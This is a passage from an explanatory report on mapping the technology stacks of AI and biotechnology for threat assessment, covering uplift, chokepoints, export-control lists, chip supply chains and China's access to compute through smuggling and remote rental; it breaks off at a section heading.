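# Mapping the Technology Stacks of AI and Biotechnology for Threat Assessment

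## Technology stacks, dual-use technology and threats

A technology stack is the set of layers of hardware, software, data, models, equipment and skill that together produce a capability. The term comes from computing. A bakery that takes orders through its own website depends on an operating system, a web server, a database and application code, and if any of these fails, the orders stop. Each is a layer, a part of the stack that has its own inputs and suppliers and that an analyst can measure separately. Engineers like stacks because they can work on one layer without thinking hard about the others. SynBioBeta, a synthetic biology news outlet, wants biotechnology to have a stack for the same reason.

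Security analysts have borrowed the idea of a technology stack to assess threats. To work out who could use a technology to do serious harm and what obstacles remain, they need to know what the technology depends on.

### The AI stack and the biotechnology stack

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, divides the AI stack into infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure means the chips, the data centres that house them, the networks that connect them and the software that runs them. Developers use it to train models, and they measure the computation this takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some models are general-purpose, such as large language models, and can perform many kinds of task. Applications use a model for a particular purpose, for instance as a chatbot or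 as an AI agent, which is a general-purpose model that can plan, use software tools and carry out tasks of many steps. The parts of the stack depend on one another, and so do the components within a layer. For example, an AI chip in a data centre is of little use without a host server to supply ordinary processors, memory, storage and an operating system. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), instead counts five layers in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, with energy at the bottom. For threat assessment, the stack also needs to include data and skilled people.

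The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), another body that Congress created, defines biotechnology in its *Appendices* (2025) as the use of science and engineering on living organisms, their parts or their products. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Introducing the Emerging biotechnology atlas*, sorts the technologies under six verbs. Microscopes let researchers *see* cells, sequencing machines *read* DNA, synthesis machines *write* it and gene-editing tools *edit* it, while specialised AI tools *predict* what molecules will do and general-purpose models *assist* the scientist. The early steps came in order because researchers had to learn to read DNA before they could write it. Laboratories use these technologies in a loop that NSCEB calls model, make and measure, in which researchers design something, build it, collect data on how well it works and start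 again. The loop also needs reagents, equipment and people who know how to run the experiments.

The two stacks meet in biological AI tools, specialised models that learn from biological data to predict or design molecules, genomes or biological processes. The best-known ones predict the shapes of proteins. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) points out that they could not have existed without decades of laborious laboratory work, because the models had to learn from proteins whose shapes researchers had already measured. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, learned from public collections of more than 170,000 protein sequences with their structures. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a survey of recent developments for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that AI agents for writing code have in turn lowered the barriers to computational biology.

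### Dual use and capability

A dual-use technology serves legitimate purposes but can also cause serious harm if misused. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies the term to a whole stack of AI, biological data and manufacturing. Each layer is useful alone, and together they can turn a digital design into a physical product, whether a vaccine or a weapon.

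The label "dual-use" is so broad that an analyst learns very little from it alone. Even a laboratory freezer is dual-use, and a drug company and a weapons programme could buy the same sequencing machine and rent the same chips. Governments therefore use narrower categories when they need a rule. NSCEB defines "dual use research of concern" as life-sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. Much depends on how one interprets "reasonably" and "significant", but the definition does exclude some research.

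Capability is a more useful idea because it describes what a particular actor can do with the parts of the stack it can reach. A pharmaceutical company and a first-year student can both obtain an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They will still have very different capabilities, because the company also has equipment, materials and experienced staff. Analysts cannot always identify a capability by assessing each part of the stack separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that agents and biological tools may together create capabilities that testers would miss by evaluating either alone.

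### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that a technology causes, compared with the best alternative available to that person. Suppose 40 out of 100 students finish a classroom exercise using textbooks and a search engine, and 46 out of 100 similar students finish it when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is six percentage points. The 46 per cent figure alone measures performance rather than uplift, because it includes students who would have finished without the chatbot.

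The field uses the term "capability uplift" more loosely than this. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) define it as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. This definition describes the system, but a threat assessment has to describe how a person's capabilities change. Their discussion of who benefits is closer to what an analyst needs. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and are still limited by their own expertise. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to put information to practical use. States may gain least relative to their already high starting level, but a small improvement can matter more when a state combines it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Chan and colleagues conclude that evaluators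 should report uplift separately for each kind of user and level of expertise. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes between lowering the barrier for newcomers and raising the ceiling on what experts can achieve.

The limit on lone actors most often cited in this literature is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or by working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. In the bakery, anybody can print a bread recipe, but judging by touch whether the dough is ready takes practice, usually beside someone who already knows how. Laboratory work requires many such judgements. In *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, a report by the non-profit research organisation MITRE for the US intelligence community, LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) treat tacit knowledge as critical to realising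 anything that an AI system proposes, and expect the lack of it to hinder most of those who try.

### Supply chains and attack pathways

Two other kinds of diagram resemble a stack but show different things. One is the supply chain, which records who provides each input. In the bakery example, the database is a layer of the stack, while the company that rents it out is part of the supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for AI in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They argue that researchers understand the layers fairly well but the links between organisations poorly. They therefore built a network in which each point is an organisation and each link is a relationship, such as supplying chips or investing money. One organisation is "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's work on AI. Starting from 36 developers of large models,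 they collected more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations.

Many firms are upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. Some links are also circular, as when company A invests in B, B in C and C in A, so the result does not look like a chain. It is also incomplete, because private deals leave no public documents.

The distinction matters for security because a stack can look reliable even when its supply chain depends on one firm. A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers control and that cannot be replaced quickly. The standard example is the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on advanced chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission identifies the Dutch company ASML as the world's only maker of these machines. A diagram of the stack's layers would not show this dependence because it would list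 only "chips".

An attack pathway is the sequence of steps that an actor must complete to cause harm. In biology, it generally runs from gathering information through design and laboratory work to release. A technology stack has no such order and implies no intent to cause harm, since hospitals and universities use the same layers every day. Even a dramatic advance in one layer can leave an actor likely to fail, though it may still raise the risk substantially. For example, if a pathway has five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. A technology that made one step certain would double that chance to about 6 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

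### When an emerging technology becomes a threat

As a working definition, an emerging threat must combine a new technical capability, a vulnerability and capable actors in a way that is difficult to mitigate.

A *new technical capability* is something that people could not do before, or could do only slowly, expensively or with rare expertise. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a potential target. In biology this could be a population without immunity or treatment, or a health system that notices outbreaks late. The Belfer Center says public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. *Capable actors* have the skill, money and access to exploit the weakness, but they must also be willing to do so. Finally, the combination must *resist mitigation*, meaning that defenders have no quick or affordable way to remove the weakness, deny access to the capability or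 limit the damage.

A threat is a capability in the hands of an actor willing to use it against a vulnerability that is hard to protect. An emerging technology supplies at most the capability. Cloud laboratories, for example, are automated laboratories that scientists can program and control remotely, and they plainly offer a new technical capability. Whether they are a threat depends on whether a customer has the knowledge and desire to misuse one, and whether the misuse could reach anything unprotected. It also depends on the operator, who can check customers, refuse work and keep records. If those controls are effective, the vulnerability is no longer hard to protect, and cloud laboratories remain a technology to watch rather than a threat.

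A threat assessment can change while the technology stays the same. For example, a new vaccine removes a vulnerability, and releasing a model's parameters makes mitigation harder because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

### What a map of the stack is good for

The most immediate use of a technology stack map is to find what an actor lacks. Economic analysts already work this way. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines models, data centres, chips and energy and concludes that the most pressing American need is electricity for large data centres. If that is right, a company with no power connection gains little from another shipment of chips. Similarly, if a hostile group has a capable open-weight model and public data but nobody with laboratory experience, a better model may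 help it less than one would expect.

Once analysts know the obstacle, they can ask which advance would remove it. For the group without laboratory experience, automation that replaces skilled hands would matter more than faster chips. Analysts can then monitor specific signs of that advance, such as the price of automated equipment or the training it requires, which a general warning about "AI and biology" would not identify. LaLonde and colleagues identify the point where knowledge on a computer becomes work in a laboratory as a key area to monitor, and give orders for suspect DNA as an example.

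The main objection to the method is that a technical map can make misuse look easier than it is. Even if every layer is marked "available", a particular group may not have access to them all, and combining them takes further work. Working with living material also takes time. The Centre for Future Generations observes that computational design can take seconds, while testing requires patient observation of living systems. Some critics go further and argue that organisation, motive and secrecy determine the outcome of weapons programmes at least as much as equipment does.

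The evidence supports the objection, though less strongly than it once did. Early in 2024, LaLonde and colleagues judged AI highly unlikely to give dramatic capabilities to an unskilled actor. Models have improved greatly since then, and that judgment is out of date for particular tools. Yet in September 2026, Chan and colleagues still found that uplift appeared mainly in digital tasks and much less in physical ones. The Belfer Center emphasizes the trend more, describing the physical bottlenecks as important but weakening. These positions are compatible because the physical barriers can still be high even as they fall. A careful map records both their height and their decline for a specified kind of actor, and treats practical skill as a separate layer.

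Analysts work in five stages. They first frame the question by naming the actor, harm and period that concern them, which sets the limits of the map. They then map the layers, record who can reach each one, and test whether the layers work together in practice. Next, they assess the resulting capability alongside the vulnerabilities, actors and defences included in the definition of an emerging threat. Finally, they project how the stack might develop and choose warning signs to track through horizon scanning, a repeated and structured search for early signs of technological change. LaLonde and colleagues advised repeating their own analysis at least once a year.

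## Choosing the question and dividing the technology into layers

Analysts use the framing question to decide where to stop mapping a technology stack, which could otherwise continue indefinitely because every machine depends on other machines and eventually on raw materials. The question should specify the actor, the harm, the period and the decision that the answer will inform. "How dangerous is AI in biology?" specifies none of these, so two competent analysts could map entirely different things.

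The actor determines which suppliers, budgets and staff are available, and the harm determines what the stack has to produce. The period determines what the analyst can treat as fixed. A new chip factory takes years to build, so it hardly matters to an assessment of the next six months, but it could be central to one that covers a decade. The decision determines which details are worth including. An official who grants export licences needs to know which inputs have only one or two suppliers, while a health minister deciding how much vaccine to stockpile can usually ignore who makes the chips.

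The layers an analyst maps depend on the question. If the question is whether a rival state can train a leading model within three years, the map starts with what goes into training, such as advanced chips in very large numbers, electricity, data centres, training data and experienced engineers, and ends with the model. If the question is whether a small group can misuse an existing model within one year, the map starts with the model, because someone else has already trained it. The rest of that map covers whatever could turn the model's output into harm, which in biology includes specialised software, materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. It should also show whether the group uses the model through a provider, which can refuse requests, or has downloaded an open-weight copy.

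An analyst who uses the wrong map will give bad advice. For example, restricting chip exports may slow a state's training run, but it does little to stop a group that can run a downloaded model on rented computers.

Governments' questions about emerging technologies are mostly about other states. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (VerWey, 2023) reviewed 20 requests for public comment on emerging technologies and supply chains that US agencies had issued since 2018. The agencies repeatedly asked how the United States compares with other countries, what risks were observable and what policymakers could do about them. Many published maps serve such comparisons between countries, and an analyst worried about a small group will be tempted to reuse one.

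### Published ways of dividing the stack

Huang's five layers are energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, each depending on the one before. They suit questions about what a country or company has to build and buy. The layers don't include data or people, so a country with plenty of power and chips but few experienced engineers would look better prepared than it is.

The US government uses a different five. Executive Order 14320, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), created a programme to help American companies sell complete AI packages abroad. Each package must contain:

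- hardware, including chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for supplying and labelling data
- AI models and systems
- measures to keep those models and systems secure
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming

This describes a product for sale, and it leaves out energy and skilled staff. Energy is presumably missing because the buyer's own grid will often supply it, although applicants must explain who will build and run the data centres.

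Even within the programme, the layers required depend on the purpose. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), "pre-set" groups of companies must cover the whole stack because they keep a standing offer open to any approved buyer, while "on-demand" groups form around one deal and need only the layers it requires. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department named the first 33 pre-set groups in November 2026, after renaming the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. On-demand applications were due to open on 30 November.

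The division closely follows the needs of trade officials, who consider how much of a package is American. For example, Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that they presume the US content is sufficient if at least 51 per cent of the hardware layer, by value, is of US origin. This rule is practical because invoices show the value of hardware, but it doesn't cover the origin of the model or its training data, which may matter more to a security analyst.

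CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, adds data, talent, capital, research, governance and security to Huang's list to compare how far different states control their own AI. Hardly any state controls all of these parts, and the longer list helps show which ones each state controls. India, for example, develops its own language models and datasets but depends on American firms for much of its cloud computing and for key chips. Singapore lacks advanced AI chips of its own but tries to keep control over governance, data and applications.

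The additions correct an omission, but some of them work poorly as layers. Capital pays for chips and engineers, so an analyst who scores it separately may count the same strength twice. Governance affects every other layer. It is often better to record each layer's cost and the rules that apply to it than to treat money and rules as separate layers. CSET's list also omits laboratories, which is reasonable in a study of national AI industries but a serious gap for anyone studying biology.

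The Belfer Center's three layers of AI, biological data and manufacturing fill that gap. They explain well how biological information becomes a medicine, but they are coarse. The AI layer includes both large language models and specialised tools that predict how the body will absorb a drug, although the two often come from different developers. No layer covers chips, electricity or trained staff, although the Belfer Center mentions trained staff elsewhere as a barrier to misuse. The manufacturing layer contains measuring instruments as well as production equipment, but these instruments also belong to the data layer because their measurements become data for the next generation of models.

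Some overlap between layers is unavoidable. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns in its glossary that some terms may fall into more than one category. This does little harm in a glossary, but in an assessment it can lead an analyst to count one shortage twice or miss it.

### Four tests for a useful layer

Since no standard division exists, analysts need a way to judge whether a proposed layer is worth having. Four tests help.

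Four questions help an analyst decide whether to treat part of a technology as a separate layer. The first is whether it can be observed separately, because the performance of the whole system alone does not show whether that layer is strong or weak. The second is whether it has distinct suppliers. If the same firms always provide two things together, a shortage of one will usually be a shortage of the other. The third is whether the user can replace it without replacing everything else. The fourth is whether a change in it could change the answer to the assessment's question.

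Whether something counts as a separate layer depends on the question. A company that trains models can swap one dataset for another before training, so a map of training should give data its own layer. A group that downloads the finished model cannot remove or exchange what the model has already learned, so for that group the original training data and the model are effectively one layer. Security measures are part of the product for a foreign buyer of an American AI package, but in an assessment of misuse they belong with the defences because they obstruct the attacker.

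A harmless project can illustrate how the tests work. A university team wants an enzyme that removes stains in cold water. It uses an AI tool to propose new proteins, orders DNA that encodes them, produces the proteins in its laboratory and measures how well they clean. The laboratory work is unavoidable because a design is only a prediction, as the Belfer Center also says of drug candidates. The team has one technician, and a round of work takes 40 working days. The following figures are invented.

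| Work in one round | Days | Belfer Center's three layers | Five narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data on known enzymes | 2 | Biological data | Data |
| Running the design tool | 1 | AI | Models and computing |
| Waiting for the DNA | 10 | Manufacturing | DNA synthesis |
| Waiting for laboratory machines | 5 | Manufacturing | Laboratory equipment |
| Preparing and measuring samples by hand | 22 | Manufacturing | Skilled staff |

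With three layers, the bottleneck is manufacturing, which takes 37 of the 40 days. Machines that work twice as fast would save only two and a half days, though the head of the laboratory might reasonably buy them after seeing this result. With five layers, the bottleneck is skilled staff. A second, equally skilled technician who took half the samples would save 11 days. Both columns describe the same project, but the broad "manufacturing" layer doesn't show that adding a technician would help most.

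The narrower layers do better on the tests. The team can see from its order records how long DNA takes to arrive, and it can change its DNA supplier without touching its machines. Equipment comes from other companies and is just as easy to track. Skill is harder to observe, but the team can record how often experiments fail and how long a new technician needs to become reliable.

Adding layers does not always improve a map. The design tool and the chips it runs on have different suppliers, and the team could replace either. The table puts them in one layer because together they account for one day, and separating them would not change what the team should do. A map of a state's effort to train a leading model might need several layers for the chips alone and would leave out the enzyme laboratory.

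The bottleneck can also move when the project changes. Once the second technician arrives, handling the samples takes 11 days and waiting for DNA takes 10, so a faster supplier becomes almost as valuable as another technician. Analysts therefore need to repeat the exercise after any large change.

### Why official lists are a poor starting point

An official list of important technologies may be too general to supply the layers. VerWey cites a count of at least 78 lists of emerging technologies from governments, companies, academics, journalists and non-profits. He finds that a general list is of little use to policymakers if it contains only the entry "artificial intelligence", because it does not show who leads, how fast they are moving or what they depend on. For example, a government that wants to protect its lead in quantum computing also has to protect its supply of special refrigerators,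 cables and wiring, which a general list is unlikely to mention.

The lists differ partly because "emerging" has no agreed definition. VerWey uses one from a survey of the academic literature, which found five common attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence over time, prominent impact, and uncertainty. Each is a matter of degree. Uncertainty is a particularly inconvenient criterion because the technologies that most clearly qualify are the ones analysts know least about.

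Analysts look for these attributes in patents, journal articles, investment records, software repositories and conference papers. If patents and papers on a subject have both multiplied over a decade, the field is probably growing. If there is no research community and no investment, the technology may be premature or outdated. No single source covers the world well, so it helps to combine them. Companies publish what suits them, and some databases include only English-language material. Venture capital funds usually run for ten years, which VerWey says encourages them to prefer software to hardware and materials, so a map that relied on investment records would tend to miss slow progress in laboratory equipment.

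A 2018 law required the US Commerce Department to identify "emerging" and "foundational" technologies for new export controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security controlled 38 technologies between 2018 and 2022. In May 2022 it stopped trying to sort them into the two groups because it had difficulty defining the terms and telling them apart. Evidently officials could agree that an item needed control without agreeing on what to call it. Analysts can also set the labels aside and focus on what an item does and who can obtain it.

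Official lists also change for reasons that have little to do with threats. In August 2026 the US government revised its list of critical and emerging technologies, which agencies use to write export rules, screen foreign investment, vet research proposals and set research budgets. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reports that the list shrank from 18 categories to 14 and lost data centres and cloud services during the largest data-centre construction boom in the industry's history. According to the article, the likely reason is that private companies are already paying for them and the government wants to spend its research money elsewhere. Anyone who used the list to identify what AI depends on would wrongly leave out data centres and cloud services.

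The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) keeps biotechnology on the list for homeland defence because it helps to counter biological weapons, but does not include it among the twelve technologies that matter most on the battlefield. Between the 2024 and 2026 lists, neurotechnologies moved to the biotechnology category and brain-computer interfaces moved to computing. A comparison of the lists would make both moves look like changes in the technology.

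### China's draft controls

China's draft export list of October 2026 is much more precise. It proposes controls on 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the draft, counts six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items. The list was still a draft in mid-November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October.

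The draft's rules for a restricted model depend on how foreigners use it. A company that installs the model on a foreign customer's computers is exporting technology and would need a licence. Installing it on the company's own cloud servers abroad also counts as an export, though The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that the licence could be automatic. The controls on exporting models do not apply if the company offers the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that customers who use the model in these ways normally receive answers but not the model's parameters, its source code or the ability to run it independently.

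This is a sensible place to draw the line for a government that wants to keep its technology at home. It is less helpful for preventing misuse, because a person who only wants answers may not care where the model runs, though the provider can at least refuse requests and keep records. The draft addresses misuse more directly in other items, such as a proposed ban on exporting certain technology for generating malicious code. The United States briefly restricted use itself. According to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models.

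The draft's rules for a model can also depend on its training data. If a company trained the model on what Chinese law calls "core data", the draft would ban the model's export even if the data never left the country. A model trained on less sensitive "important data" would generally need a licence, unless that data is legally public or, under further conditions, makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total.

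Capability is harder to define. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis of the draft, sets out three thresholds, any of which would bring a model's core technology under control: training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. The draft doesn't specify who would rank the models, and ranking high on a single measure, such as number of users, might be enough. Parameters are easier to count, but a developer could build a model just below the limit. The choice of measure greatly affects which models are covered. In October 2026, four Chinese models exceeded the parameter threshold, but no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit. This is partly because many Chinese developers are short of chips and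 build large models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one task.

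## Mapping chips and computing power

Chinese developers are short of the most advanced chips because few companies can make them and US export controls bar those companies from selling them to China. But a developer can still use these chips by renting time on them in another country. A map of computing power, or "compute", therefore has to cover both how companies produce chips and how others get access to them.

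### From chip design to cloud access

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but do not manufacture them, a business model called "fabless". Their engineers use specialised design software and often license ready-made blocks of circuitry. They then send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for outside customers. The largest foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, serves both firms.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds up the circuits in layers. Deposition tools add a film of material, lithography machines print a pattern with light, and etching tools carve the pattern in. These tools come from other companies, most of them American, Japanese or Dutch. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet machines can still produce chips that are only somewhat less advanced, and Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* says the Chinese foundry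 SMIC reportedly used these machines to make the chips in Huawei's 5G phones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that EUV machines use different optics, light sources and materials from the older ones, so a foundry can't upgrade an old machine to EUV.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed very close to the processor to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging then joins the parts and connects them to a circuit board. A shortage of memory or packaging can hold up production even if the foundry has spare wafers, so an analyst who looks only at the foundry can miss the constraint. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. By 2028 the figure could be around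 1 per cent if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

Analysts can use these links between steps to check their figures. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* uses estimated chip sales to calculate the memory, packaging and wafers needed to make those chips. If these amounts far exceed what the industry could have supplied, the sales estimate is probably too high.

Finally, an operator installs the chips in a data centre and connects them to power. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that expresses each chip's performance relative to Nvidia's H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that these chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Shipments exceed working capacity because new chips may wait to be installed. Once the chips are running, the operator can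 rent them to customers anywhere, who send code and data over a network and get results back.

### The Supply Chain Explorer

The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of CSET, publishes the Supply Chain Explorer, a map of how companies make advanced chips. It doesn't extend to the data centres that use the chips. The Observatory's *Documentation* describes the map's data as five linked tables. The miniature version below covers one step, lithography, with market shares from Lin, who used older Explorer data.

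| Table | What it records | Entries in the miniature version |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Broad phases of production | Fabrication |
| Inputs | Processes, durable tools, and materials that production uses up | Photolithography (process); EUV machines and resist-processing tools (tools); photoresist (material) |
| Providers | Firms and countries | ASML, Netherlands; Screen and Tokyo Electron, Japan |
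| Provision | Who supplies which input, with market share if known | Netherlands: EUV machines, 100%; Japan: resist-processing tools, 96% |
| Sequence | Which input goes into which, and which is a type of another | EUV machines are a type of lithography equipment; the equipment, tools and photoresist go into photolithography; photolithography leads to etching |

Resist-processing tools coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, before printing. Suppose an analyst wants to know what would happen if Japan stopped exporting. The provision table lists Japan as the source of nearly all resist-processing tools, and the sequence table connects those tools to photolithography. A new factory could therefore have all the ASML machines it wanted and still be unable to use them, which an analyst who knew only about ASML's monopoly would miss. The miniature lists no supplier of photoresist,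 and the real tables also leave some market shares blank.

The "type of" links are useful because a broad category can hide a monopoly. Lithography equipment has more than one supplier because Japan's Nikon makes some older machines, but only ASML makes EUV machines.

In July 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory replaced most of its 2019 figures with market data from 2024 and added shares for individual companies. Figures for some inputs still date from 2019 or 2022. The newer data matter most for China. *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* reports that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in etching, deposition and polishing equipment between 2019 and 2024, but that lithography was still a critical constraint.

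The Explorer assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A French company would count as French even if all its factories were in Asia. Ownership can also shift market share from one country to another. Lin credits Britain with 43 per cent of the market for core chip designs because of Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner. Under the Explorer's current rule, that share would presumably count as Japan's, even though Arm's engineers have not moved.

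The location of a company's headquarters is a reasonable guide to which government could order it to stop selling, but an analyst needs to know where the chips are made to judge what an earthquake or a blockade would interrupt.

### Testing for a chokepoint

Analysts often start by measuring how concentrated the market is. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares:

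HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000 (100²). Two suppliers with shares of 90 and 10 per cent score 8,100 + 100 = 8,200, and three equal suppliers score about 3,333. Squaring the shares gives more weight to large suppliers, whose loss would hurt buyers most.

The HHI depends on whether suppliers are counted by country or by company. In Lin's data, two American companies made all the world's electrochemical coating tools. The HHI is 10,000 by country, but it would be 5,000 by company if the two split the market evenly. The country figure is more useful for assessing the risk of an American export ban, and the company figure for assessing the risk of a factory fire.

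Allies can also act as one supplier. Japan had 53 per cent of the market for advanced photomasks, the templates that carry the circuit pattern, while the United States had 40 per cent and Taiwan 7 per cent. That gives an HHI of 4,458. If Japan and the United States imposed the same controls, they would in effect be a single supplier with 93 per cent of the market, and the HHI would rise to 8,698.

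The Explorer uses a simpler test based only on countries. It gives an input the darkest shade if suppliers from one country hold more than 75 per cent of the market, and a medium shade if suppliers from three or fewer countries hold 75 per cent.

None of these measures can show that an input is a chokepoint. Japan had 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, which puts the HHI above 7,700, far higher than for photomasks. But wafer handlers are relatively simple, and Lin lists five other places that already make them, including China. American companies had 96 per cent of the market for chip-design software, yet many countries design chips, and software is easier to transfer than a machine the size of a bus.

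An analyst has to ask how long it would take to replace the supplier, how much the buyer has in stock, and whether the buyer can get the input indirectly. Suppose a factory uses 100 drums of a chemical a month, has 600 in its warehouse, and would need 24 months to find and approve a new supplier. If its only supplier stops selling, the factory runs normally for six months and then stands idle for 18.

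Now suppose a trader in another country can still send the factory 50 drums a month. The stock lasts 12 months instead of six, and the factory then runs at half speed for the other 12, so it loses six months' worth of output rather than 18. The market is equally concentrated in both cases, but a route that carries half the normal supply cuts the lost output by two-thirds.

Stockpiled materials such as photoresist get used up, but a tool such as a lithography machine can keep working for years if its owner can get spare parts and repairs. AI chips are also durable, so a ban on selling them to a country slows the growth of its computing power but leaves it with the chips it already has.

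### How countries divide the world's computing power

Nobody has a complete register of AI chips, so published figures are estimates. They also measure different things, because a chip, its owner and its user can all be in different countries. Epoch AI made all the estimates below except the last, which is from ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

| What it measures | Estimate | Date | Method |
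|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up | United States 72%, China about 10% | Chips since 2022, published October 2026 | Customs records and estimates of domestic production |
| Who owns them | Five US companies, 71% | End of 2025 | Company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and study of data centres |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 | Reports of diverted chips and of resale in China |
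| Large clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents | November 2026 | A model of Chinese computing power |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI finds that their combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent. This does not confirm the 72 per cent figure for the United States, because the five companies own data centres in many countries and other owners have chips in the United States.

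CSET gives a different split, with the United States controlling 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent. The two figures for China measure different things, so the gap between 15 and 10 per cent does not show that China is falling behind. China's numbers are also the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in one dataset of large clusters as a lower bound, because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

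Smuggling is one reason for the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, although the table's median estimate of them would amount to roughly a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It collected allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. Separately, it estimated how many chips dealers were selling inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then be sold, so the two results should roughly agree, and they overlap substantially.

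Trade records offer another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't prove that smuggling occurred.

### Remote access

Renting chips is harder to detect than smuggling them, because no chip crosses the Chinese border and, until recently, most renting seemed legal. Since October 2023, US rules had barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether it covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold only computing time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that such a service fell outside its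 rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

Companies in Southeast Asia could therefore buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers, according to a China policy expert cited in Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (2026). As the business grew, data-centre operators in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, increased their contracted capacity from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 by August 2026, according to the Chinese magazine *Caijing*'s *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). People in the industry told the magazine that many Chinese companies now train their models abroad and run them in China, where the chips are weaker.

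A map of chip shipments would miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it would make Malaysia look like a considerable AI power. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it had put the overall share at more than a third, so the exact fractions deserve little confidence.

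For example, the White House has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Customs records would show that those chips are in Thailand and ownership data would show who bought them, but only the rental contract would link them to Moonshot.

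Sales records can mislead as well. *Caijing* reports that Nvidia bills about 22 per cent of its revenue to addresses in Singapore, but that more than 99 per cent of that equipment goes elsewhere. A chip in use by a Chinese company could therefore appear under Singapore in Nvidia's accounts and under Malaysia in customs data.

### The rule of November 2026

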